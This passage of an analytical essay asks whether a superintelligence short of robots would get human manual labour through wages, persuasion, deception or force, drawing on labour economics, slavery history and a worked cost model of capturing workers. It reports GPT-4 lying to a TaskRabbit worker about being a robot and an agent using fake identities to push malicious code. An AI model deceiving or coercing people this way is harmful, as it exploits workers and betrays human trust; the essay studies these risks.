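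Davidson and Hadshar's own footnotes contain a little evidence for his view. For a separate calculation about robots, they cite a study that measured performance in dollars. Performance one standard deviation above the median was worth twice the median, two standard deviations seven times, and three standard deviations 25 times. A normal distribution cannot produce these numbers. They may not apply to manual work, where there is a limit to how fast anyone can lay pipe.

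The dispute matters here mainly because a fat tail in worker productivity would probably come from better judgement rather than greater speed. A mechanic worth ten others is likely to be one who finds the fault on the first try and doesn't wreck the gearbox. A superintelligence could give every worker this kind of judgement at once. So if Manheim is right, directed human labour would be worth more than the tenfold estimate implies, especially in repair work, where a wrong decision does more damage than working slowly.

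### People as engines and people as hands

People are a poor source of mechanical power. A worker who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of energy. Working at a steady 75 watts for eight hours, that person delivers 0.6 kilowatt-hours, about a fifth of the intake. An electric motor would need less than 0.7 kilowatt-hours to do the same work, or roughly ten cents' worth of electricity. The gap widens when growing the food is included, because crops store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels convert about 20%. On those figures, a field covered in panels could do about ninety times as much mechanical work as the labourers it would otherwise feed.

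A system that had electric motors would therefore not use people to turn wheels or haul ore, let alone as batteries. But hardly anyone in a modern economy earns a living by supplying energy. An electrician uses very little energy to tighten a terminal screw. She is useful because she can reach the terminal, notice if it is the wrong one and feel when the thread has stripped.

For work like hers, the human body uses fairly little energy. It runs its muscles, senses and brain on about 100 watts, the figure that Davidson and Hadshar use for a robot as efficient as a person. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short paper on automation and growth, Bara (2025) estimates that dexterous handling or navigation takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. A leading data-centre chip of the early 2020s manages about 10¹⁵ and draws around 700 watts, so at the bottom of Bara's range the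 computing alone would use several times as much power as a whole person. The top of the range would require a thousand such chips for each robot, which is hard to believe when four-legged robots already cross rough ground with a small computer on board. Still, a robot electrician would not obviously use less energy than a human one.

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, goes further in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) and argues that energy might sometimes favour people. He imagines superintelligent firms competing to grow in a market with almost no political restraints. He thinks energy cost might decide whether these firms use people or machines for jobs that need no great physical or mental ability. They might also keep human workers because people consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines depend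 on minerals that are getting scarcer. The argument about minerals seems weak for a gap of a few years, because the world is very unlikely to run out of metals in that time.

Pueyo briefly mentions another reason to use human workers at first, "the big stock available". During the gap, this would probably matter more than energy. Billions of people already exist, while each robot has to be built. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years and costs around $300,000, according to one participant in the debate over AI and wages, but families and governments have already paid that for existing workers. A system that needed an electrician tomorrow would compare the cost of a day's work from an existing person with the price of a machine that might not be on sale.

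It would also be nearly impossible to increase the number of workers in time. In Warwick's scenario, machines raise labourers on human farms until the age of 12 before putting them to work. If the gap lasts two to five years, the first of those children would be no older than five when it closed. Such farms would therefore be no use for filling the gap, and the only relevant workers would be those already alive when it opened.

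### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less of other output by doing it than anyone else would. He can have one even if a machine does the task better. In this example, a robot is better than a person at both of two jobs:

| | Circuit boards made in an hour | Cables fitted in an hour | Boards given up for each cable |
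|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a system has one robot, needs ten cables fitted each day and otherwise wants as many boards as possible. The robot and a person can each work ten hours a day. If the robot works alone, it spends five hours on the cables and makes 100 boards in the other five. If the person fits the cables, the robot can make boards all day and produces 200. The person adds 100 boards to the day's output, though he could have made only ten himself. Any wage between ten and 100 boards leaves both the system and the person better off.

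People would often do even better than this in the physical gap, since they would fit some cables faster than the robot. But the person in the example is so valuable because there is only one robot and its time is scarce.

Now suppose the system can have as many robots as it likes for $10 a day each, including wear, power and repairs. A robot can fit the ten cables in half a day, for $5, so the system would pay a person no more than $5 to do it. If food and shelter cost $8 a day, he cannot live on his wages. He still has a comparative advantage in cables, and fitting them is still the best job available to him, because boards now cost five cents each to make and a day spent making them would earn him only 50 cents.

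Enslaving this worker would not be profitable either, because the system would have to spend $8 on his upkeep to get work that a robot does for $5. The system might do better to leave him free, since he may have savings or relatives to cover the shortfall, while a captor would have to pay the full cost of keeping him alive. Low wages are therefore not evidence that slavery would be profitable. Once human labour is worth less than the cost of subsistence, a system has no economic reason to hold people for it.

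Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general case with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ. L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because *a* is less than one, the wage falls as labour increases.

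The wage depends heavily on what grows alongside labour. If *a* is 0.6 and AI able to do any human job, including physical ones, multiplies the labour supply by 100, the wage drops to about 16% of its old level when technology and capital stand still. If capital also grows a hundredfold and *b* is 0.4, the wage returns to where it started. If land is in short supply, so that *b* is only 0.3, the wage settles at about 63% of its old level with the same growth in capital. Better technology can offset any of these losses, and Barnett thinks it might keep wages stable or rising for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and land and energy remain limited. In January 2025 he guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

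Barnett's argument applies most directly once the gap is closing, because he assumes AI that can fully replace people in physical work. Before that, AI would multiply the number of planners and engineers but not the number of manual workers. More planners would generally make each manual worker more productive, much as better technology does in his formula.

### What happened to the horses

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok used comparative advantage to argue that human labour would keep its value even if AI could do everything people do. Several critics asked him about horses. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe horses' displacement in their survey, drawing on the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it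 was too low to pay for their feed.

Tabarrok answered that engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses, meaning that they were better by about the same factor at everything. AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, so people would keep a large relative advantage in some jobs and could specialise in them. He added that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors, and that people own the machines, so they would spend some of the new wealth on things other people make.

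His critics did not think horses and engines had been such perfect substitutes. Unlike an engine, a horse can graze, heal itself, find its own way home and reproduce. Buyers chose engines anyway because they were cheaper for the job, even if an engine didn't replace the same number of horses in every job. The critics also stressed that wherever engines were even slightly better, manufacturers could mass-produce them faster and more cheaply than anyone could breed horses. Similarly, an AI company can start another copy of its software in minutes, while raising a new human worker takes two decades.

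One critic described the 100 watts that a human body needs as a "biologically-imposed minimum wage" and asked what would happen when a better AI could run on ten. The economist Ben Golub complained that this is a cost, not a wage. The distinction matters here because even a slaveholder who pays no wages has to supply that energy.

Tabarrok's argument is stronger during the physical gap than afterwards, because the gap consists of large differences in relative skill, which he says horses lacked. The case that would worry him is the reverse, in which machine intelligence stalls while robotics advances greatly. His point about ownership doesn't help if the system is misaligned and controls the wealth itself. A system whose goal is to compute more digits of pi would also have no preference for handmade goods. The critics seem right about mass production, but their argument depends on building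 good robots quickly, which the system cannot yet do.

The history of horses also suggests that the value of labour can rise before it collapses. Railways carried goods long distances but not to the door, so for decades they gave horses more work and made their labour more valuable. Later machines removed that value. A superintelligence without enough machines to do physical work might likewise make human labour more valuable for a time.

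Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a different problem with relying on trade to keep people safe. Comparative advantage explains how two parties can gain from trade, but it assumes that both will remain. A powerful system might be able to eliminate its trading partner and build a better one, as people clear a forest to make room for houses. During the gap this would be self-defeating, because it would remove the only workers able to build the replacements. That reason for restraint would weaken as more robots were built.

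### As robots multiply

Economic models of the transition tend to show wages rising before they fall. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy in which AI grows at the speed of computing while physical capital and labour do not. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), extra intelligence is worth less and less because it must be paired with physical work. AI takes over mental tasks first and pushes people into physical ones. Wages could rise or fall, because automation raises total output but also crowds more people into the remaining jobs. In their main simulation, wages rise and then fall. Stull (2025), in *How might AI shape the future of work?*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, where both researchers work, adds that wages rise again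 if AI keeps expanding once automation is widespread.

Bara reaches a related result by assuming that physical tasks take far more computing power than mental ones. In his numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 100% to about 50% when AI takes over the mental task, then to zero when it takes over the physical one. If some essential physical task could never be automated, labour would keep a share of income permanently.

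The dates in Bara's example deserve little trust. He calculates that the physical task becomes automatable after about 92 years by treating the world's AI capacity as 10²² operations per year, but his introduction gives that number per second. Using the per-second figure and changing nothing else shortens the wait to about six years. The example also has only half a million full-time workers to replace, which makes the wait too short, and it leaves out the time needed to build robot bodies. The dates are less believable than the pattern, in which people keep a substantial share while the economy needs them for something essential and lose it when it doesn't.

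The value of labour would probably fall faster for some jobs than for others. Early in the gap, there would be many jobs that no robot could do at any price, so a worker would be worth whatever the system would lose if the job went undone. If a failed pump would shut down a data centre, a person who can replace it might be worth thousands of dollars an hour. Once a robot could do the job, its cost would limit what the worker was worth. A $30,000 robot that lasted three years and worked 24 hours a day would cost about $9 per eight-hour shift, plus power and repairs. In many countries that would be close to what it costs to keep a person alive. The value of a packer's work might fall to that level while a plumber's was still hundreds of dollars a day.

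The value of human labour also depends on whether one considers all workers together or each worker separately. Losing all its human electricians could ruin a system's plans, but losing one would matter little if thousands of former accountants could do her job with spoken guidance from an AI. Davidson and Hadshar are therefore unsure whether pay for physical work would rise. They suggest that AI direction might make workers more interchangeable and their wages more equal.

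The period when human labour is highly valuable might also be brief. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, describes a world in which AI rapidly solves robot control and companies rush to build billions of robots. If he is right, human labour would be worth most in the first few years, and the system would have reason to get as much of it as it could in that time, much of it for building the robots that would replace the workers.

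A superintelligence would have a strong reason to obtain human labour during the gap, especially at the beginning. That reason alone would not favour force over wages. A system that stood to gain $300 a day from a worker could spend nearly that much on wages, or on guards and fences, and would choose whichever got more work for the money.

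## How do AI systems get people to do physical work for them today?

AI systems already get people to work for them on a small scale, and none has needed to use force or confinement. They pay, instruct and sometimes deceive people, which software can do over the internet without a body. None of these systems is superintelligent, and none was trying to assemble a labour force. In nearly every case, a person told the software to hire someone or designed it to manage people who already had jobs. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a superintelligence could get people to work for it than of which methods it would prefer.

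### The TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known case, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team was checking whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. The version they tested could not process images, so it could not solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The researchers therefore had it hire someone through TaskRabbit, a site where people take on odd jobs.

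The transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the researchers gave GPT-4, although it omits the account details and the exact wording of the prompts. They prompted GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browser for it, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described the screen to it in text.

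With this help, GPT-4 handled the hiring fairly well. It wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within minutes. But 2Captcha's login page had a new puzzle, and GPT-4 planned to give it to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the puzzle either. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot, entered the answer and got another puzzle.

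The worker then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle, and GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip. The puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

Vice reported at the time that GPT-4 had deceived a person "to get what it wanted done". GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the plan to hire someone came from the researchers. The blogger thinkingaides complains in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that most people have heard only sensational versions of the story. Those versions also make the lie sound more useful than it was. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle for money before he asked his question, so the lie got GPT-4 at most one more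 answer, which arrived too late. He did all the work on a screen, and TaskRabbit classed the job as data entry.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays once someone completes it, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The tasks include checking that a shop exists at its listed address and holding up a street sign for a photograph. According to the founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks of its launch. By July, the company claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

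Completed jobs are much harder to find. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, or roughly 1,800 per task. Some tasks had room for hundreds of people, usually to follow a social media account, but there were still about 45 workers for every place. The people or agents who posted the tasks had marked 37 as completed, but the site's records listed no worker for 35 of them. The median task paid $25 per worker and attracted 29 applications.

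The site may have hidden or deleted other finished tasks, and some people may have done work that it didn't record. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

AI agents also do less of the hiring than the company's publicity suggests. Two-thirds of the tasks came through the ordinary web page, presumably mostly from people. The other 99 came through channels built for software, which both agents and people running scripts can use. Workers could do more than nine-tenths of the tasks remotely. One exception, posted by an account called Clawdia, was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell,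 explaining "I need a body". Mehta and Deshkumar think these accounts were probably automated, but they cannot rule out that a person was behind them.

Even so, the sign-up numbers suggest that an agent with money would have no trouble finding people for small jobs, such as filming a street corner for $25. They are weaker evidence that people would do hard or dangerous work, such as climbing an electricity pylon, because signing up carries no obligation and JURIST's writer joined mostly out of curiosity.

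RentAHuman also makes it easy for an AI to hire people without their knowing that it is an AI. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through the software channels. GPT-4 had to answer a direct question about whether it was a robot, but an agent on RentAHuman could often avoid that question because the site had already labelled it as human.

### Shops with an AI manager

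Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has tried letting one employ people for longer periods. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that in April the company gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop, choose the stock and hire the workers. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes employees greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handles prices, stock and suppliers.

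Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay (Fortune, 2026). That protects the workers, but it also means we can't learn much from the shop about how an AI manager would treat people if treating them badly saved money.

So far the staff seem to have had too little management. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had done so. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs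 prompted it to look up its own policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit.

Publicity is clearly one reason the shop exists. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the start-up. The shop is also losing money. Its balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, though some of the difference was presumably spent on setting it up.

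Andon Labs' café in Stockholm uses an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Mona applied for the permits, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed people by phone and hired baristas, according to Euronews (2026). It was worse at telling them what to do. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By May, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

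This is far less than the tenfold rise in output that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI direction. In the café, much of the useful knowledge passed from the workers to the manager. A superintelligence would presumably have the knowledge about eggs that the manager lacked, and would remember its own attendance policy. Hiring did not need to improve, because job advertisements, phone calls and wages were enough to staff both businesses. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Time magazine that AI systems will be "bottlenecked by physical labour", and his company's agents have so far dealt with this by employing people.

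### Software that manages warehouses and deliveries

Far more people get instructions from software in warehouses and delivery, although most of that software is much simpler than Luna. In an Amazon warehouse, a handheld scanner shows workers which item to fetch and records how quickly they work. In a letter that The Verge reported on in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. In a little over a year, the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The French data-protection authority later found that Amazon's system in France flagged scanners idle for ten minutes and recorded pauses as short as one minute.

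Delivery apps apply the same kind of control across a whole city. The app offers a courier a job at a stated price, suggests a route and tracks the courier's phone. Couriers can usually decline a job, but the company can close their accounts if their ratings fall too low.

People set the targets in these businesses, so the software is not pursuing goals of its own. But its use does make AI-directed human labour less speculative. A system directing a million workers could use existing methods to assign tasks and detect when people stopped working, and would mainly have to give better instructions. The workers are also free to leave, and a warning threatens them with the loss of their income. How much that frightens someone depends on how badly they need the job, so a manager could demand a great deal from desperate people without confining them.

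### Persuasion and deception

A system that had little money, or wanted something people would not normally sell, might try persuasion instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well current models persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

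Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

The fourth experiment is more relevant to labour because it asked people to give something up. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

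Fifteen pence is a much smaller sacrifice than a day's digging. The participants had also signed up for a paid online study, and text may have suited the AI better than it suited canvassers who were used to talking to people in person. But a system that recruits workers can usually offer wages too, so it only has to persuade people who are already tempted by the money. One reassuring conversation may be enough to persuade someone who doubts that an unfamiliar employer is real or wonders what the equipment is for.

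The reassurance need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many false claims it made. Deception does not always work. In a deliberately permissive test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

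The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months after the donation experiment and detected no effect on a new decision to give. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would matter little for a parcel delivery the same afternoon but more for work that took years, although an AI manager that spoke to its workers through an earpiece could try to persuade them again on every shift.

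## Would force get more work out of people than pay or persuasion?

AI systems can already hire and persuade people, so a superintelligence would have reason to use force only if force got the work done on better terms. Slaveholders, feudal lords and ordinary employers have faced the same choice, and economists have studied it in some detail. Their models suit the question because they leave out cruelty as a motive and assume that an employer chooses between threats and wages based on which is more profitable. But these models describe human employers, so applying their results to a superintelligence is an inference.

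### Why scarce workers invite serfdom

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) argues that slavery and serfdom are more likely where workers are scarce than where they are plentiful. If good farmland is free to anyone, a peasant can grow as much on his own plot as on an estate, so a landlord has to pay him nearly everything he produces. Giving the landlords all the land doesn't help them much, because they bid against each other for the few workers and wages rise again. The bidding stops only when the government forbids peasants to leave. Each landlord can then keep whatever his peasants produce beyond what they need to live on. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist at once, though any two of them can.

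His main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates instead. But many peasants left for newly conquered land along the Volga, and powerful landowners lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants moving, and it gradually did. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later.

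Domar admitted that a shortage of workers alone does not produce serfdom, because a government also has to enforce it. The Black Death made workers scarce in England, yet serfdom did not return. He suspected that landowners could not unite to restore it because those who had lost the most peasants hoped to attract other landowners' peasants. Historians largely dismissed his hypothesis, according to a summary from the University of Warwick (2018), but one large test supported it. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie analysed 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

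During the physical gap, a superintelligence with mines to dig and few robots would be short of manual workers, much like a landlord with empty fields. But in Russia the magnates, who could outbid everyone else, favoured free movement, while the soldiers, who had land but little money, wanted peasants tied down. This suggests that a superintelligence that earned easily from software, design or trading would, like the magnates, give up little by paying wages. If it were also the main employer in a region, it would have few rivals to bid against. The temptation to use force would be greater if several AI systems wanted the same electricians and kept driving up their pay.

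### What makes a threat worth its cost

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model around what a worker loses by refusing a job. The employer spends money on "guns", which include guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts as well as weapons. If a worker's outside option (what he would get by leaving) is worth ū and the employer has g worth of guns, refusing leaves him with only ū − g, so he will accept worse terms. The employer can see whether the job succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so it pays him only for success.

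Each unit of guns lowers that payment by the same amount. Suppose a worker would want $30 for a success, and a threat lowers this to $20. The threat saves the employer $5 on average if the worker has a 50% chance of succeeding, and $9 if he works harder and has a 90% chance. Threats are therefore worth more to the employer when the worker makes more effort. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's notation, the employer keeps adding guns until the cost of one more, η·χ′(g), equals the worker's chance of success, *a*.

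In this model, a shortage of workers has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the price of what they produce, so the employer gains more from their effort and from the threats used to extract it. But it also raises wages elsewhere. Workers with better alternatives cost more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and spends less on threats. Coercion increases only if the shortage raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of leaving.

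Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this might explain why population losses had opposite effects across Europe. In the west, the shortage of workers gave peasants better opportunities, particularly in towns, and serfdom declined. In the east, it probably raised the price of farm produce more than it improved peasants' alternatives, and serfdom spread. Armed groups seem to face a similar problem with recruits. Blattman (2010) explains in *The economics of child soldiering* that able people have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so threats and tricks work only on the less able.

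AI would make manual work more valuable during the gap, and it might also destroy the office jobs that people could otherwise take. According to the model, both effects would encourage a superintelligence to use coercion. This is a better argument for force than any in Warwick's book, because it does not assume that machines would imitate human conquerors.

The model's weakness is that it includes no subsistence cost, so an employer can keep gaining by pushing workers' pay towards zero. In reality, an employer has to keep captives alive, and people with no good alternatives will accept low wages without being threatened. Domar pointed out that in a poor and crowded enough society, a free worker costs little more than a slave, so owning people becomes pointless. If AI left billions of people desperate for work, they would be easier to coerce but also cheaper to hire.

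### Effort and care

Threats also suit some jobs better than others. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Fear of pain can make someone dig faster, and an overseer can see whether he is digging. Fear is much less useful for work like pruning a vine or looking after a sick animal, and ordinary rewards are usually better, because frightened people make mistakes and resentful people can do damage that nobody notices until later.

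In the blog post *Serfdom versus slavery*, which draws on this argument, Lorenzo (2015) gives sugar, cotton and mining as examples of unpleasant but easily supervised work that slaves or other bonded workers often did. Many Roman slaves did skilled work, which seems to be an exception, but they had something to gain by working carefully because owners often freed their slaves, who could then join ordinary society. A captor who offers rewards like this gives up part of the saving that made captivity attractive.

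Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason why coercion is rare in careful work. Their model implies that employers coerce more productive workers more heavily, so captives have little reason to learn skills that only help their captor. They would rather learn skills they could use if they escaped. This might be less of a problem for a superintelligence than it was for a Roman landowner, since the AI could give workers much of the knowledge through an earpiece, but they would still need practice to develop manual skill.

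Cheap surveillance would reduce the cost of using force. One overseer can watch a gang in a field, but not a thousand electricians in separate buildings. An AI could watch all of them through the cameras it was already using to direct their work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's equations also imply that threats become more valuable when the employer can observe and dictate effort. Each dollar's worth of threat then saves a full dollar in wages, rather than a fraction that depends on the chance of success. Employers who rely on pay would benefit from surveillance too, because they would no longer pay people for idle time.

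Cameras are also better at detecting laziness than carelessness. They would have the most difficulty checking work done in awkward spaces or by touch, which is also where people keep their advantage over robots. A captive mechanic could overtighten a fitting behind a boiler so that it cracked a month later, and the system might never find out whether she meant to. One $50,000 failure in every 2,000 hours of work would add $25 an hour to the cost of her labour. A paid mechanic could do the same damage, but she would have less reason to.

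So pay would often work better than force for the jobs left to people. Digging trenches and carrying boxes upstairs are exceptions, since an AI could easily see whether someone had done them. Force might be profitable for such jobs for a while, though robots would probably take them over fairly early too.

### How productive were slave gangs?

Economists once widely assumed that slavery would die out because slaves were less productive than free workers. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman challenged this in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They calculated that slave farms in the American South were about 35% more efficient than free farms in the North, meaning they got more output from the same amounts of labour, land and capital.

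They gave much of the credit to gang labour. According to the National Humanities Center, planters using this system divided cultivation into simple tasks that they could supervise closely. Field hands worked in lock-step under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. Fenoaltea would expect punishment to be effective for this sort of work.

Critics objected to both the measurement and the interpretation. Gavin Wright argued that the figures came from a year with an exceptionally good cotton harvest and strong demand, which made Southern farms look more efficient than they normally were. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch found that freed people cut their working hours by roughly a third after emancipation. If so, much of the plantations' output came from making men, women and children work longer than they would have chosen to.

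Acemoglu and Wolitzky partly agree with both camps. Their model predicts that coercion raises effort, which fits Fogel and Engerman's view that slaves produced a great deal. But they also conclude that coercion is always socially inefficient, because employers spend resources merely to take something from workers, and on this point they consider their model much closer to Ransom and Sutch. The model also offers an explanation for why gangs disappeared after slavery ended, which Fogel and Engerman found puzzling. Planters got less effort once they could no longer coerce workers, and if gangs had been productive enough to compensate workers for the misery, planters could have paid people to stay in them.

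A system that did not care about people would have no reason to worry about the social inefficiency of forced labour, since the workers would bear most of it. It would care about output, and the plantations show that force can produce a lot of output from simple work. However, a planter who wanted more labour usually had to get it from the people he already owned. A superintelligence with money could hire a second shift from billions of potential workers, so it would rarely need anyone to work 16 hours a day.

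### Forced labour today

Forced labour is still common. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization, the anti-slavery group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency, estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or 3.5 in every thousand people in the world. States imposed 14% of it, for example by abusing prison labour or conscription. Another 23% was commercial sexual exploitation. The other 63%, about 17 million people, worked for private employers in ordinary industries. Construction had 16% of the adults in this group, though it employs only about 7% of the world's workers. But 1.4 million were domestic workers, whose jobs often require care, so Fenoaltea's distinction holds only as a tendency.

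The most common method these employers used was to withhold wages, so that workers would lose what they had earned if they left. This affected 36% of people in forced labour exploitation. One in five faced threats of dismissal. Confinement and violence were less common, although ILO, Walk Free and IOM stress that they were not negligible. On fishing boats, some migrants have to pay a "runaway guarantee" before they start, and forfeit it if they quit early. An AI system could use most of these methods with only a bank account and a contract.

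The International Labour Organization estimates that forced labour generates profits of $236 billion a year, or about $10,000 per victim, according to the United Nations' *ILO / Forced Labour Report* (2024). CTV News reports that the total is for 2021. But 73% of it came from commercial sexual exploitation, where the annual profit per victim was $27,252, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Global forced labour generates $236 bn in illegal profits* (2024). Other private forced labour generated only $3,687 per victim.

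That is a strong enough incentive for a labour contractor with thin margins, but it would matter much less to a superintelligence. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate and a more cautious version of it imply that an AI-directed worker in a rich country would produce goods worth $120,000 to $240,000 a year. The $3,687 would be between 1.5% and 3% of that output. The comparison is rough because wages vary so much between countries, and withholding an American labourer's whole wage would save far more. Still, a mistreated worker who broke one expensive machine could wipe out years of savings on that scale.

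The figures show that forced labour can survive even where it is illegal and free workers are available, and that it often depends on deception. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that many present-day cases begin with an employer who promises good conditions and then does not let people leave. A system that was good at persuasion could easily recruit this way. But if its persuasion worked well enough, it might not need to trap or guard anyone, because workers who believed in their employer would come back the next day.

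### A worked example

Capture is mostly an up-front cost, so whether force is cheaper depends heavily on how long the captor needs the worker. Suppose a system can hire people for $30 an hour, and call what a paid worker does in an hour one unit of work. The cost of a unit of forced work is then:

(upkeep and guarding per hour + capture cost ÷ hours held) ÷ effort

Suppose, using invented numbers, that upkeep and guarding cost $10 an hour, each capture costs $50,000, and a captive does half as much per hour as a paid worker. If the system needs only 2,000 hours of work from a captive, the capture adds $25 to each hour, bringing the total to $35. At half a paid worker's output, that comes to $70 for the work a paid worker does in an hour.

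| Hours of work from each captive | Years at 2,000 hours a year | Forced work, per unit | Paid work, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | $70 | $30 |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | $40 | $30 |
| 10,000 | 5 | $30 | $30 |
| 20,000 | 10 | $25 | $30 |

Force breaks even with pay once a captive has worked 10,000 hours. If the gap lasts two to five years, a captive working normal hours would provide 4,000 to 10,000 hours, so paying would be cheaper in nearly every case. Warwick's labourers, who work almost 16 hours a day, would do 10,000 hours' worth of work in less than two years, but only if they worked as fast as people on normal hours, which seems unlikely.

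The general formula for the break-even point is the capture cost divided by (effort × wage − hourly upkeep). In the main example, that is $50,000 ÷ ($15 − $10). Because the difference at the bottom is so small, modest changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| What changes | Hours needed for force to break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 |
| Surveillance raises a captive's effort from 50% to 75% | 4,000 |
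| A captive works as hard as a paid worker | 2,500 |
| A captive's effort falls to a third | Never |
| Deception cuts the capture cost to $5,000 | 1,000 |
| Persuasion gets people to accept $25 an hour | 20,000 |

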